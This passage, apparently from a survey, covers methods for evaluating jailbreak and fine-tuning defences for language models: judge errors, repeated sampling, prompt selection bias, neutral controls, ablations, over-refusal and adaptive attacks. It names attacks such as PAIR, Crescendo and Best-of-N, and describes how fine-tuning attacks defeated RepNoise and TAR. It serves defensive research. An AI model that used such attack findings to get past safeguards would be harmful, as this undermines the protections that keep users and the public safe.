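Low-resource languages rank as the best attack under the keyword rule but the worst when Qwen3-30B scores the responses. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives the attacker nothing useful.

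The classifier differs from both the keyword rule and Qwen3-30B in more than strictness. It rejected all 150 DeepInception results, of which Qwen3-30B accepted 56, but accepted 94 low-resource results, of which Qwen3-30B accepted four. No single adjustment could therefore convert the classifier's scores into Qwen3-30B's.

Some of the gap may also come from how each method handles multiple responses. The keyword rule counts a success if any response passes, and the Qwen3-30B judge's result is the highest score among the responses. The classifier scores only one response, which a separate scoring model selects. The comparison is therefore between complete scoring procedures, not three judges applied to the same text.

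The Qwen3-30B column isn't a gold standard either. Nobody has validated that model with these instructions, and it also wrote the persuasive prompts that its scores rank first. Its average scores nearly match the share of scores above 0.5 for almost every attack and model, which means that it rated most responses close to 0 or 1, although the scale has intermediate values.

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna, using Qwen3-30B to score them.

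| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised budgets | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The number of responses alone may not explain the reversal, because the change also cut rewriting's starting points from five to one. The revised budgets still don't equalise computation, since rewriting makes extra model calls to rephrase prompts and check for refusals.

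In another experiment, they sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2 100 times at temperature 0.8. With one response per request, all three procedures had given Llama 2 an ASR of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3-30B. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

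Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a single refusal can hide unsafe behaviour that repeated sampling reveals. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Luo and Han measured only 9% for plain requests to Llama 2 with 80 queries each. They used different requests, a different judge and different decoding settings from Nguyen and colleagues, and we can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered most. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the complete experiment and do not claim statistical significance for any of their results.

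### False successes over many attempts

If a judge wrongly labels a harmless response as a success with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-f)^K$. At $f=1\%$ and $K=50$, this is 39.5%. A system that never gives a harmful answer could therefore have a measured ASR of nearly 40%, even with a judge that is 99% accurate on harmless responses.

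Beyer and colleagues conclude that researchers need to account for the judge's false-positive rate when an attack makes many attempts, and should check apparent successes by hand where possible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a large audit of five attacks on four open models. People reviewed 6,642 of the responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, and labelled 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and non-harmful responses.) The labellers counted even partial compliance as harmful, so an unusually strict definition of harm doesn't explain the low figure.

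Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited most from false successes. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of all the attacks. Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, and Best-of-N had the lowest. This correction is rough because it ignores how many responses were flagged per request, and a request with six flagged responses is more likely to have produced a harmful one than a request with one. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

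The "coin flip" in the title refers to the performance of four other judges, which did only slightly better than chance on these responses. A judge would be much more accurate over a whole evaluation, since the audit left out the obvious refusals that a judge gets right. But a single flagged response is enough to count a request as broken, so difficult responses like those in the audit determine an any-of-$K$ rate.

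### Prompts kept because they worked

A researcher testing a defence may start with prompts that have already broken the undefended model, because prompts that never work seem uninformative. The undefended ASR on this set is 100% by construction. But some prompts got into the set through a lucky response, so the ASR will tend to fall through regression to the mean when the researcher runs them again, even without a defence.

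Suppose a researcher tests 100 prompts, of which 50 work 90% of the time and 50 work 10% of the time. On the first run, about 45 of the first group and five of the second succeed, and the researcher keeps those 50. On the second run, about 41 of them succeed, because $45\times0.9+5\times0.1=41$. The ASR has fallen from 100% to 82% without any change to the model, so a defence with no effect would appear to reduce it by 18 points.

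In general, the expected rate on the second run is the average of $p^2$ divided by the average of $p$. The rate falls further if the researcher tries each prompt several times before giving up on it. With up to ten tries in the example, all the strong prompts and about 33 of the weak ones succeed at least once, and the rate on the next run is 58%.

Monteuuis and colleagues found signs of this effect when they kept a prompt only after ten successes in a row, whereas attacks usually keep one after a single success. The change raised the ASR by 12 to 30 points in a later test that required ten harmful verdicts from a judge that was itself random. Some of the improvement may therefore come from keeping clearer responses rather than more reliable prompts.

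The solution is to generate fresh responses from both systems. In the example, the undefended model and the useless defence would then both score about 82%. The responses used to select the prompts can't serve as the baseline, even if the researcher saved them.

Greedy decoding makes lucky responses less of a problem because a second run will usually produce nearly the same text, but prompts can still be selected because of judge errors. If a prompt got into the set because the judge wrongly scored a response as a success, rerunning the same model and judge will probably reproduce the mistake, and the inflated baseline will look stable.

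Testing only on prompts that succeeded against the original model also misses cases where a defence makes the model answer requests it previously refused. Such a test would mostly miss Aligner's higher ASR on plain requests, for example. Evaluations need to include the full set of prompts and label any results that come from a selected subset.

### How much judges disagree

Beyer and colleagues scored 5,269,564 responses with two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned model. They found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. The 24% discrepancy was among models that all derive from Mistral 7B. This is a problem for defence research because a model with a training defence also derives from its undefended baseline, and a judge's bias can evidently differ between models that share an origin.

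Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, so other studies compare judges with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two datasets. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, performed best. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the 400 responses in JailbreakQR and 95.2% of the 330 in JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT's scoring instructions came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, followed by HarmBench's classifier.

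JailMeter-Eva contains no explicit refusals, and people labelled only 73 of its 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. A judge that labelled every response a failure would therefore be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's judge was 85.5% accurate, and its published precision and accuracy imply about 55 correct successes, 30 false successes and 18 misses. Its ASR would be 26%, compared with 22% from the human labels. These rates are close only because the misses offset many of the false successes, and the gap would change on a system that produced a different mix of the two errors.

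Mu's ranking should be read with some caution. One of the datasets comes from the JADES group and the other from the JailMeter group, although JADES did well on both. Mu also ran five of the evaluators on the same model at temperature 1 to isolate the effect of the scoring method, so the JailbreakBench result doesn't describe the Llama 3 70B judge that the benchmark uses.

The model used as the judge can greatly affect how many responses are counted as harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared HarmBench's classifier with three general chat models on 596 human-labelled responses. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall (the share of harmful responses it finds) of 0.974. The chat models had similar or better precision, between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. For every 100 responses that people labelled harmful, the classifier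 flagged about 117, including 19 by mistake, while the chat model with the lowest recall flagged only six or seven.

Recall may be this low because a safety-trained judge refuses to process harmful text. Mu chose an uncensored model to avoid such refusals.

Judges sometimes agree with each other. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral 7B gave very similar ASRs for responses from two commercial models. Such agreement is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues found groups of responses on which several judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels, so a majority vote among judges won't necessarily help.

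A comparison of two systems may hold even when judges disagree about the absolute rates. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, tested whether attaching an unrelated picture to an attack prompt makes certain defences more effective. In the most extreme case, adding the picture reduced the ASR with a defence called ECSO from 83% to 10%. They had three more judges score the same responses from 40 experimental conditions.

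The direction of the effect and its statistical significance were the same under all four judges. On one attack that uses code, however, their absolute ASRs differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because some judges counted partly completed code as a success and others didn't. Zhang and colleagues say that this doesn't affect their claims, which are about paired differences. That is fair for the direction of the effect but not for its size, because if the first condition's ASR is only 30% under a stricter judge, it can't drop by 73 points.

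Rescoring stored responses takes little compute compared with generating them, so a defence paper can easily report results from two or more judges. If the judges disagree about which system is safer, the paper needs human labels to support its claim of a gain.

### Judge temperature and repeated verdicts

A judge that samples its verdict can label the same response differently from one run to the next. Monteuuis and colleagues measured this by having their Llama Guard judges label each response up to ten times. Under their strictest rule, a response counted as a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful".

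With the judge at temperature 0, the number of verdicts made no difference, because the judge always repeated itself. Raising its temperature to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was for the Crescendo attack, from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule. (The paper's introduction describes this 54-point effect as an increase in the single-verdict ASR, but the results section reports a fall.)

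Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 should reduce the number of responses that pass all ten checks, meaning that the judge calls them harmful every time. Suppose the judge calls a borderline response harmful 90% of the time at temperature 1. The response then passes all ten checks with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. At temperature 0 the judge would always choose the more probable verdict, so the response would always pass. With a single check, raising the temperature can increase or decrease the number of passes, because a response that the judge calls harmful 40% of the time at temperature 1 never passes at temperature 0.

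In Monteuuis and colleagues' standard setting, increasing the number of verdicts from one to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. PAIR's ASR, for example, dropped from 96% to 80%. They take this as evidence that single verdicts overstate success, and they recommend using more than five.

However, part of the drop comes from requiring unanimity. If the judge recognises a clearly harmful response 95% of the time, that response has only a 60% chance of being judged harmful in all ten checks. Unanimity reduces false successes but increases misses. A majority vote over several verdicts also reduces noise, without requiring every verdict to be correct.

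Temperature 0 is the simplest choice for the judge in a defence comparison. The main objection to greedy decoding in the tested model is that users receive sampled answers, which doesn't apply to the judge because it is only a measuring instrument. A stable verdict may still be wrong. The judge's temperature and voting rule also have to be the same for both systems. If a researcher used one verdict for the baseline but required ten unanimous verdicts for the defended system, the change of rule could produce a gain of 12 to 24 points.

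### When a defence changes the judge's errors

Even with identical judge settings, a defence that changes the style of responses can change the judge's error rates. For example, a training defence called circuit breakers makes the model produce incoherent text when it starts to generate something harmful. According to Beyer and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues found that judges wrongly flagged responses from these models more often than those from the baselines. These errors make the defence look worse than it is.

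A defence can also benefit from a judge's mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues cite a study in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A defence that leads the model to apologise and then answer might fool a judge in the same way. In Schwinn and colleagues' own audit, a judge's accuracy varied with the combination of attack and model. The audit did not include defences, so there is little direct evidence of how common the problem is.

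Checking a sample of responses from each system by hand can show whether the judge treats the two systems alike. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for any new attack or defence. For a defence, that means checking another 100 from the undefended model.

The sample should include responses that the judge flagged and responses that it did not. If $m$ is the share that the judge flags, $a$ the share of flagged responses that people call harmful, and $b$ the share of unflagged responses that people call harmful, the estimated true rate is

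$$\hat\alpha=m\,a+(1-m)\,b$$

Suppose the defence adds cautious wording that makes the judge miss more harmful answers.

| | Undefended model | Defended system |
|---|---|---|
| ASR according to the judge ($m$) | 50% | 30% |
| Flagged responses that people call harmful ($a$) | 90% | 91% |
| Unflagged responses that people call harmful ($b$) | 10% | 26% |
| Estimated true rate | 50% | 45.5% |

The gain is 20 points by the judge's labels, but the real gain is about 4.5. Checking only the flagged responses would not reveal the discrepancy, because the judge's precision is almost the same on both systems. Schwinn and colleagues' correction, which Gao also recommends, multiplies the ASR by precision. Here it gives 45% and 27%, which is still a gain of 18 points. The correction works when false successes are the main problem, as they are for attacks with many attempts, but it can't account for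 harmful answers that the judge misses.

When a request is scored over several attempts, the human check has to use the same rule as the score. If the judge counts the request as broken, people read the flagged responses and decide whether at least one is harmful. If the judge counts it as safe, they need to read all the responses, because a single harmful one among 50 would make that verdict wrong. If there are too many to read, they can check a random selection.

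Labellers shouldn't know which system produced a response, though they may guess if one system always opens with the same warning. They also need to use the same definition of success as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice, whereas StrongREJECT scores how convincing and specific an answer is. If a labeller uses one definition and the judge uses the other, they can disagree without either making an error.

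## Controls that isolate the defence's own effect

Once people have checked the judge's labels on both systems, an evaluator knows fairly well how often each system gives harmful answers. To credit the difference to the defence, the evaluator also has to rule out anything else that changed between the two runs as the cause.

### Building the comparison

The evaluator starts from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) and runs the full list of requests through the pipeline twice, first with the defence off and then with it on. If the defence retrains the model, the baseline is the checkpoint before retraining. A baseline copied from another paper is a poor substitute even if the listed settings match, because papers rarely report stop strings, kernels or white space.

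A defence's code often changes other settings too, such as by using a new chat template and a longer token cap. The evaluator can run the undefended model with the new template, then with both the new template and the new cap, and then add the defence. The difference between the last two runs is the defence's effect under the new settings.

It also helps to run the undefended baseline twice to measure how much the results vary without a defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this with an attack that searches for prompts from scratch in each run. The sets of requests on which the attack succeeded in two undefended runs had a correlation of only 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The attack would therefore also fail in a second undefended run on many of the requests that a defence appears to protect.

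Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests to Vicuna. A guard model lowered this rate to 3%, and a voting defence similar to SmoothLLM to 65%. The rates for the other five safeguards fell within the interval for the undefended model.

### Reading a two-by-two table

When an evaluation uses two protocols, the clearest design is to test both systems under each. The opening example compared an undefended model at 40% under protocol A with a defended one at 20% under protocol B. Suppose the evaluator then tests one of the two missing combinations and gets 22%.

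| | Protocol A | Protocol B | Effect of the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence off | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Defence on | 22% | 20% | 2 points |
| Effect of the defence | 18 points | 4 points | |

The main effect of the defence is the average of its two effects, $(18+4)/2=11$ points. The main effect of the protocol is $(16+2)/2=9$ points. The interaction is again $18-4=14$ points.

Comparing cells diagonally mixes the two main effects. Comparing the baseline under A with the defence under B gives a gain of $40-20=20$ points, which is the sum of the main effects, $11+9$. Comparing the baseline under B with the defence under A gives $24-22=2$ points, which is their difference, $11-9$. The same defence could therefore look very effective or nearly useless depending on which protocol each run used.

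With an interaction of 14 points, the average effect of 11 points describes neither protocol, so a paper should report all four cells. The size of the interaction also depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as proportions. If a defence cuts the ASR from 40% to 20% under A and from 20% to 10% under B, its effects differ by 10 points, but it halves the ASR under both protocols.

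The design needs many runs if the protocols differ in many settings. Five settings with two values each make 32 protocols, or 64 runs with the defence on and off. Changing one setting at a time from a reference protocol takes only 12 runs. This approach misses interactions between settings, but it finds any single setting that greatly changes the defence's effect.

### Neutral controls

A safety prompt or training defence could change a model's behaviour just by adding text or training. A neutral control therefore adds the same amount of text or training, but with content unrelated to safety. For a system prompt, the control is a harmless prompt of about the same length in the same position.

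Earlier work found that long harmless text can weaken refusals by itself, so a defence tested with such text needs a baseline that includes it too. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) placed increasing amounts of text from old books between a safety prompt and a jailbreak. The safety prompt protected the model less as the text grew longer, and eventually the model did worse than with the same text and no safety prompt.

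Lowet and Kurzeja's main experiment has a neutral control for training. They used a language model to write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have). They used almost the same procedure to produce a control set of similar size from a handbook about careful work, which has no content about values. They then trained small add-ons, either extra weights or adjustments to internal activations, for a model on each set.

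The control add-ons themselves made jailbreaks more successful and sharply reduced refusals of harmless requests, which fits earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. This changes how to read the result for the safety add-ons. Suppose the ASR is 30% for the undefended model, 40% for the model with neutral training, and 20% for the model with safety training.

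| Comparison | Gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training against no training | 10 points | What a developer gets by adopting the defence |
| Safety training against neutral training | 20 points | What the safety content of the training contributes |

Both are valid answers to different questions, but stating in an abstract that the defence "reduces ASR by 20 points" would mislead a developer whose existing model has had neither kind of training.

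Lowet and Kurzeja also subtracted the control add-on from the safety add-on and used the difference as a defence. Against multi-turn attacks, the safety add-on raised the share of failed jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points over the undefended model, and the difference raised it by about 30. They argue that subtraction cancels the shared effects of style and format. Subtraction could also work more directly, because the control makes the model refuse less and subtracting it should make the model refuse more. Testing the model with only the control subtracted would show how much of the gain comes from this direct effect.

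Prompts that contain examples allow a similar control. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) combines two safety prompts with either three examples of refusals or three ordinary exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France. This separates the effect of showing refusals from that of showing any examples. Every run with examples also includes a safety prompt, so the design can measure only what the examples add to such a prompt.

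### Taking a composite defence apart

Many defences have several parts, and testing the whole defence cannot show which parts are needed. The usual test removes one part at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. Luo and Han's results for input guards allow this comparison for three parts of a four-part filter. The average reduction covers five attacks on two models, and utility means the quality of answers to ordinary instructions.

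| Input guards in use | Average reduction in ASR | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Without the perplexity filter | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| Without gpt-oss-safeguard | 90.2% | −12.1% |
| Without WildGuard | 87.2% | −9.6% |

On its own, the perplexity filter reduced ASR by 19.2%. In the combination it contributed only 1.2 points, because the other guards already blocked most of what the filter catches. In the utility column, removing gpt-oss-safeguard appears to make utility worse by 0.6 points. Differences of that size are probably noise, since any of the guards can block a message and removing one should not make utility worse.

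Removing one part at a time can also mislead. If two guards block the same prompts, removing only one changes nothing, and an evaluator might conclude that neither matters. Also running each part alone would reveal the overlap. The order in which parts are applied can matter too. In Luo and Han's tests, applying a self-reminder and then a set of refusal examples reduced ASR by 21.9%, while the reverse order reduced it by 30.5%.

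The results for separate parts do not predict the whole. If two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same harmful prompts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two layers that each let 30% of attacks through would together let 9% through if they failed independently, but 19.5% if their failures had a correlation of 0.5. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who use this formula, found that combining separate measurements of the parts also underestimated false refusals. They estimated that their full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

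### RepNoise and TAR under small changes

RepNoise and TAR failed when they were re-evaluated unchanged, which shows how much a defence's original results can depend on the evaluation protocol. Both try to stop attackers from removing safeguards from open-weight models by fine-tuning, so the case is about evaluation method and not about how well either defence resists jailbreak prompts.

RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR, in the version tested here, tries to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and keep an attacker from restoring it. Its effect is measured by accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. TAR's developers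 claimed that it resists attacks of up to 5,000 training steps.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the evaluations with the published models and code. The RepNoise evaluation had turned off shuffling of the training data and used greedy decoding, which left no randomness. They turned shuffling on and ran the attack with five seeds. The published results fell within the range they found, but in the worst run at two of the learning rates, the attack made the defended model almost as harmful as it made the original model.

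TAR failed in the same way. In the original evaluation, two attacks failed completely and a third restored accuracy to about 45%. With five seeds per attack, the best run of every attack restored accuracy to over 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

If the result for a defended model is the attacker's best of five runs, the undefended model needs five runs too, and Qi and colleagues gave it five in their RepNoise comparison. The best run is the relevant one for a claim of security, because an attacker with the weights can keep trying. It doesn't measure the defence's average effect, so they also plot the mean for RepNoise.

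Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face, keeping the same hyperparameters. The attacks became more consistent, and the model with RepNoise was no better protected than the undefended model. For TAR, changing only the learning-rate schedule made an attack that had sometimes failed succeed consistently. TAR's developers had already found that a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute largely defeated it, but they did not stress this in their claims.

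The last change was to the prompt. The standard test gives the question as plain text and checks which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the question in Llama 3's chat template, the first version of TAR wrote free text, so they had GPT-4o and human readers extract the answers. Accuracy rose from about 25% to above 45%. Changing the template therefore also changed how answers were read. Whichever change raised the accuracy, the result shows that the model had kept some of the knowledge.

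A second version of TAR, released after the developers removed contaminated training data, did not show this jump. But it often produced nonsense when asked harmless biology questions, and both versions badly damaged the model in other areas.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
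| Harmful answers (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The last two rows are the most problematic for a safety method because the model answered other kinds of harmful requests more often after the defence than before it.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed only how long the attacker trains. They applied six defences against harmful fine-tuning to four open models, and ran the same attack at three learning rates on each defended model and its undefended counterpart. The model became more harmful in all 72 defended runs, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

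That average compares each defended model with itself before the attack, so it shows that protection was incomplete, but not that the defence had no effect. Comparing defended models with their undefended counterparts gives more direct evidence. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on another model, Zephyr. If testing had stopped early, several of the other defences would have appeared to give protection that further training removed.

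### What CASCADE's rules make equal

Luo and Han's CASCADE is among the more careful attempts to compare prompt defences under common rules. It starts with 19 attacks and 15 defences. Luo and Han test the attacks on six undefended models and select five representative ones. They then measure how much each defence, or combination of defences within a stage, harms ordinary answers, and test the least harmful ones against the five attacks. Finally, they combine the best configurations from different stages.

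Five fairness rules govern this procedure:

- Every attacker controls only the user's message.
- Attacks in the same subcategory get the same number of queries, from 5 to 80 depending on the subcategory.
- Defences advance according to their rank on utility within comparable groups, because Luo and Han found any fixed limit hard to justify.
- Attacks keep the same query budgets when they face a defence.
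- Final recommendations consider utility and efficiency as well as ASR.

The judge runs at temperature 0, and all target models have reasoning switched off. These rules, together with the shared requests, sampling settings, judge and token caps, remove most of the mismatches described in earlier sections. No defence can score better because it was tested with fewer attempts or a stricter judge than the others.

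The strongest single defence was WildGuard as an input filter, which reduced ASR by 79.9% on average. Combinations did better.

| Recommended for | Reduction in ASR | Change in utility | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (six components) | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Utility (four components) | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Low memory use (two components) | 86.7% | −9.6% | none |

Luo and Han measured ASR reductions on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 but utility on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so a defence's ASR reduction and utility score describe different models. They also measured utility at temperature 0 but ASR at temperature 1. They tested utility first and excluded defences that harmed ordinary answers before measuring how much those defences reduced ASR. SmoothLLM, for example, is among the 15 defences but not in the results against attacks.

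Luo and Han mostly use the original developers' settings for helper models inside attacks and defences, with some substitutions. For the in-context defence, which supplies examples of refusals, they use ten examples where its developers used one or two. Some results therefore apply to Luo and Han's version of a method rather than the developers' version, though these choices may be reasonable.

A follow-up on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fixes the biggest of these problems by measuring ASR and utility on the same model. The security combination reduced ASR by 100% on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also rejected 7.6% and 8.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, respectively, while the undefended models rejected none. The low-memory combination rejected only 1.2% on each model, but had the worst answer-quality scores, at −6.3% and −10.1%. Developers would choose different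 combinations depending on whether they prioritised false rejections or answer quality, so comparisons need to define "utility" as well as ASR.

### The cost on harmless requests

A system can reach an ASR of 0% by refusing every message. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) therefore measures over-refusal at the same setting that produced each ASR, with the defence on and off. On one model, over-refusal was 32% both with and without the defence, so a reader who saw only the figure with the defence on would have wrongly attributed the over-refusal to the defence.

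Long and colleagues distinguish two ways a defence can lower ASR. A safety shift makes the model more likely to refuse everything, while better discrimination widens the gap between how it treats harmful and harmless requests. In their tests, an undefended model that reads images and text refused 14% of harmful requests and answered 97% of harmless ones. After fine-tuning on safety data, it refused 50% of harmful requests but answered 88% of harmless ones. When asked instead to analyse the user's intention first, it refused only 20% of harmful requests but answered 99% of harmless ones.

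The survey of agent jailbreaks by Mia and colleagues has enough data to compare defences on both attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal, provided the reader keeps its prompt sets separate. For Llama 3.1 8B, one ASR comes from 200 plain harmful prompts in XSTest, and another is averaged over nine jailbreak attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Over-refusal comes from 250 harmless XSTest prompts, none of which contains a jailbreak.

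| System | ASR, plain requests | ASR, nine attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.5% | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| SafeProbing | 2.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.5% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| In-context defence | 2.0% | 20.2% | 7.2% |
| Aligner | 23.8% | 4.2% | 16.4% |
| Goal Prioritization | 0% | 6.2% | 17.6% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 21.1% | 46.8% |
| JBShield | 0% | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Robust Aligned | 0% | 6.7% | 100% |
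| Prompt Guard | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Five defences reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on plain harmful requests, but they also refuse between 17.6% and 100% of harmless ones. Robust Aligned refused every harmless XSTest prompt and still had an ASR of 6.7% under attack, so refusing every prompt in one set does not guarantee refusal in another.

### Comparing at equal over-refusal

The fairest comparison is between defences that refuse about the same share of harmless requests. SafeProbing, SafeDecoding and the in-context defence all refuse between 6% and 8%, slightly less than the undefended model. Of the three, SafeProbing has by far the lowest attack success rate (ASR). Aligner and Goal Prioritization have ASRs similar to SafeProbing's but refuse more than twice as many harmless requests.

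For defences without a close match, a crude imaginary rival is useful. Suppose a developer simply refuses a random share $q$ of all messages. If the undefended model has an ASR of $a$ and an over-refusal rate of $r$, the new rates are

$$\mathrm{ASR}=(1-q)\,a,\qquad \text{over-refusal}=r+q\,(1-r)$$

To match Erase-and-Check's 46.8% refusal rate, the developer would have to refuse 42% of messages at random. That would lower the ASR under attack from 34.0% to 19.7%, slightly below Erase-and-Check's 21.1%, so the defence did no better than random refusal on these two measures. JBShield does only a little better than random refusal at a matched rate, with an ASR of 3.6% against 4.6%, whereas Goal Prioritization beats its matched random baseline by 24 points.

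The benchmark overstates how well random refusal works, because an attacker could get past a refusal by asking again. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different datasets. Random refusal is a minimum standard, and a defence that fails to beat it has not shown that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Some defences have a tunable setting, such as a filter's threshold or the strength of an adjustment to the model. The evaluator can tune these defences to the same over-refusal rate and compare their ASRs directly. The evaluator should choose each setting using separate harmless prompts, then check the rate again on the test prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their threshold filters to block 1% of 805 general instructions, but the rate was different on other collections of harmless text.

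For defences with no adjustable strength setting, a plot of attack success rate against over-refusal shows the same information. *TERM* (2026) includes such a plot for each of three models, comparing its own method with seven other defences and the undefended model. A defence that is worse than another on both measures needs some other advantage, such as speed, to be worth using.

XSTest's harmless prompts are plain questions, while many attacks disguise requests as code or stories. A defence that refuses anything in an unusual format would therefore appear to cause no extra refusals of harmless requests. Testing the defence on harmless requests written in the same formats as the attack prompts would reveal these refusals.

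### When the baseline is already near zero

Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B answered only about five of the 200 plain harmful requests, so a defence could prevent at most about five harmful answers. The in-context defence lowered the share answered from 2.5% to 2.0%, a difference of one request. This test can hardly show that a defence helps, though it can show that one does harm, as it does for Aligner.

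The nine attacks leave more room for a defence to lower the attack success rate (ASR), but the amount varies by attack. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on none of the 50 requests and one other attack on only one, while AutoDAN succeeded on 76%. Averaging over all nine lowers every defence's measured gain, because two of the attacks almost never succeeded in the first place. Results for each attack are more informative. With the in-context defence, GCG's ASR was 0%, but AutoDAN's fell only to 66%.

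A defence has more room to lower ASR on a weaker model. Luo and Han used Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because their attacks almost never succeeded in trial runs on the strongest commercial models. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, their five attacks had succeeded against 91% to 100% of requests. But a defence that works on a weak model may not help a better-protected one. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the voting defence lowered ASR on Vicuna but not on the better-protected Llama 2, even with identical inputs.

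It makes sense to test both a model with room for improvement and the model people will use. If every available attack has a near-zero success rate on the second model without the defence, the evaluator can say that the defence does not hurt, but that the test cannot show a benefit.

### Static and adaptive tests

Sending one fixed set of attack prompts to every system takes few resources, treats the systems equally and lets the evaluator compare results request by request. But a defence can block these prompts by disrupting features that an attacker would have no reason to keep. A static test can therefore rank defences against existing prompts, but it provides limited evidence of how they would fare against an attacker who adapts to each defence.

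One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards reads the model's internal activations to detect harmful prompts. On ordinary test data, it gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attack adapted to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found more generally in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

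In an adaptive test, the systems no longer face the same prompts, so the attacker's effort has to match instead. The attacker runs a separate search against each system, including the undefended baseline, with the same number of queries or steps and equal knowledge of how the system works. Equal effort can still be too little, so Zloczower and colleagues repeat advice from earlier research on adversarial attacks to plot success against the length of the search and check that doubling it doesn't help. If the curve is still rising at the end, the low ASR may only mean that the search stopped too early.

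The choice of adaptive attack also matters. The guard model that held Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack to 3% let through 19% of a second kind, which had one thirtieth of the search budget. An adaptive result is therefore a lower limit on what attackers can do, because a failed attack may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong one. It is still much better evidence of robustness than a static result.

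### Common or recommended settings

Developers can object that a common protocol is unfair if they designed their defence for a particular temperature, prompt or number of copies and it does badly under other settings. A comparison that uses one configuration for every method could then measure how well each method suits that configuration rather than how well it defends.

The objection is strongest for settings that are part of the defence itself. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) handles these sensibly in its comparison of defences for diffusion language models, which fill in a response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Two defences that only add text to the prompt use the same decoding as the undefended model. A third, DiffuGuard, works by changing the decoding, so it keeps its published procedure. Other settings follow each method's released code, without tuning on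 the test attacks.

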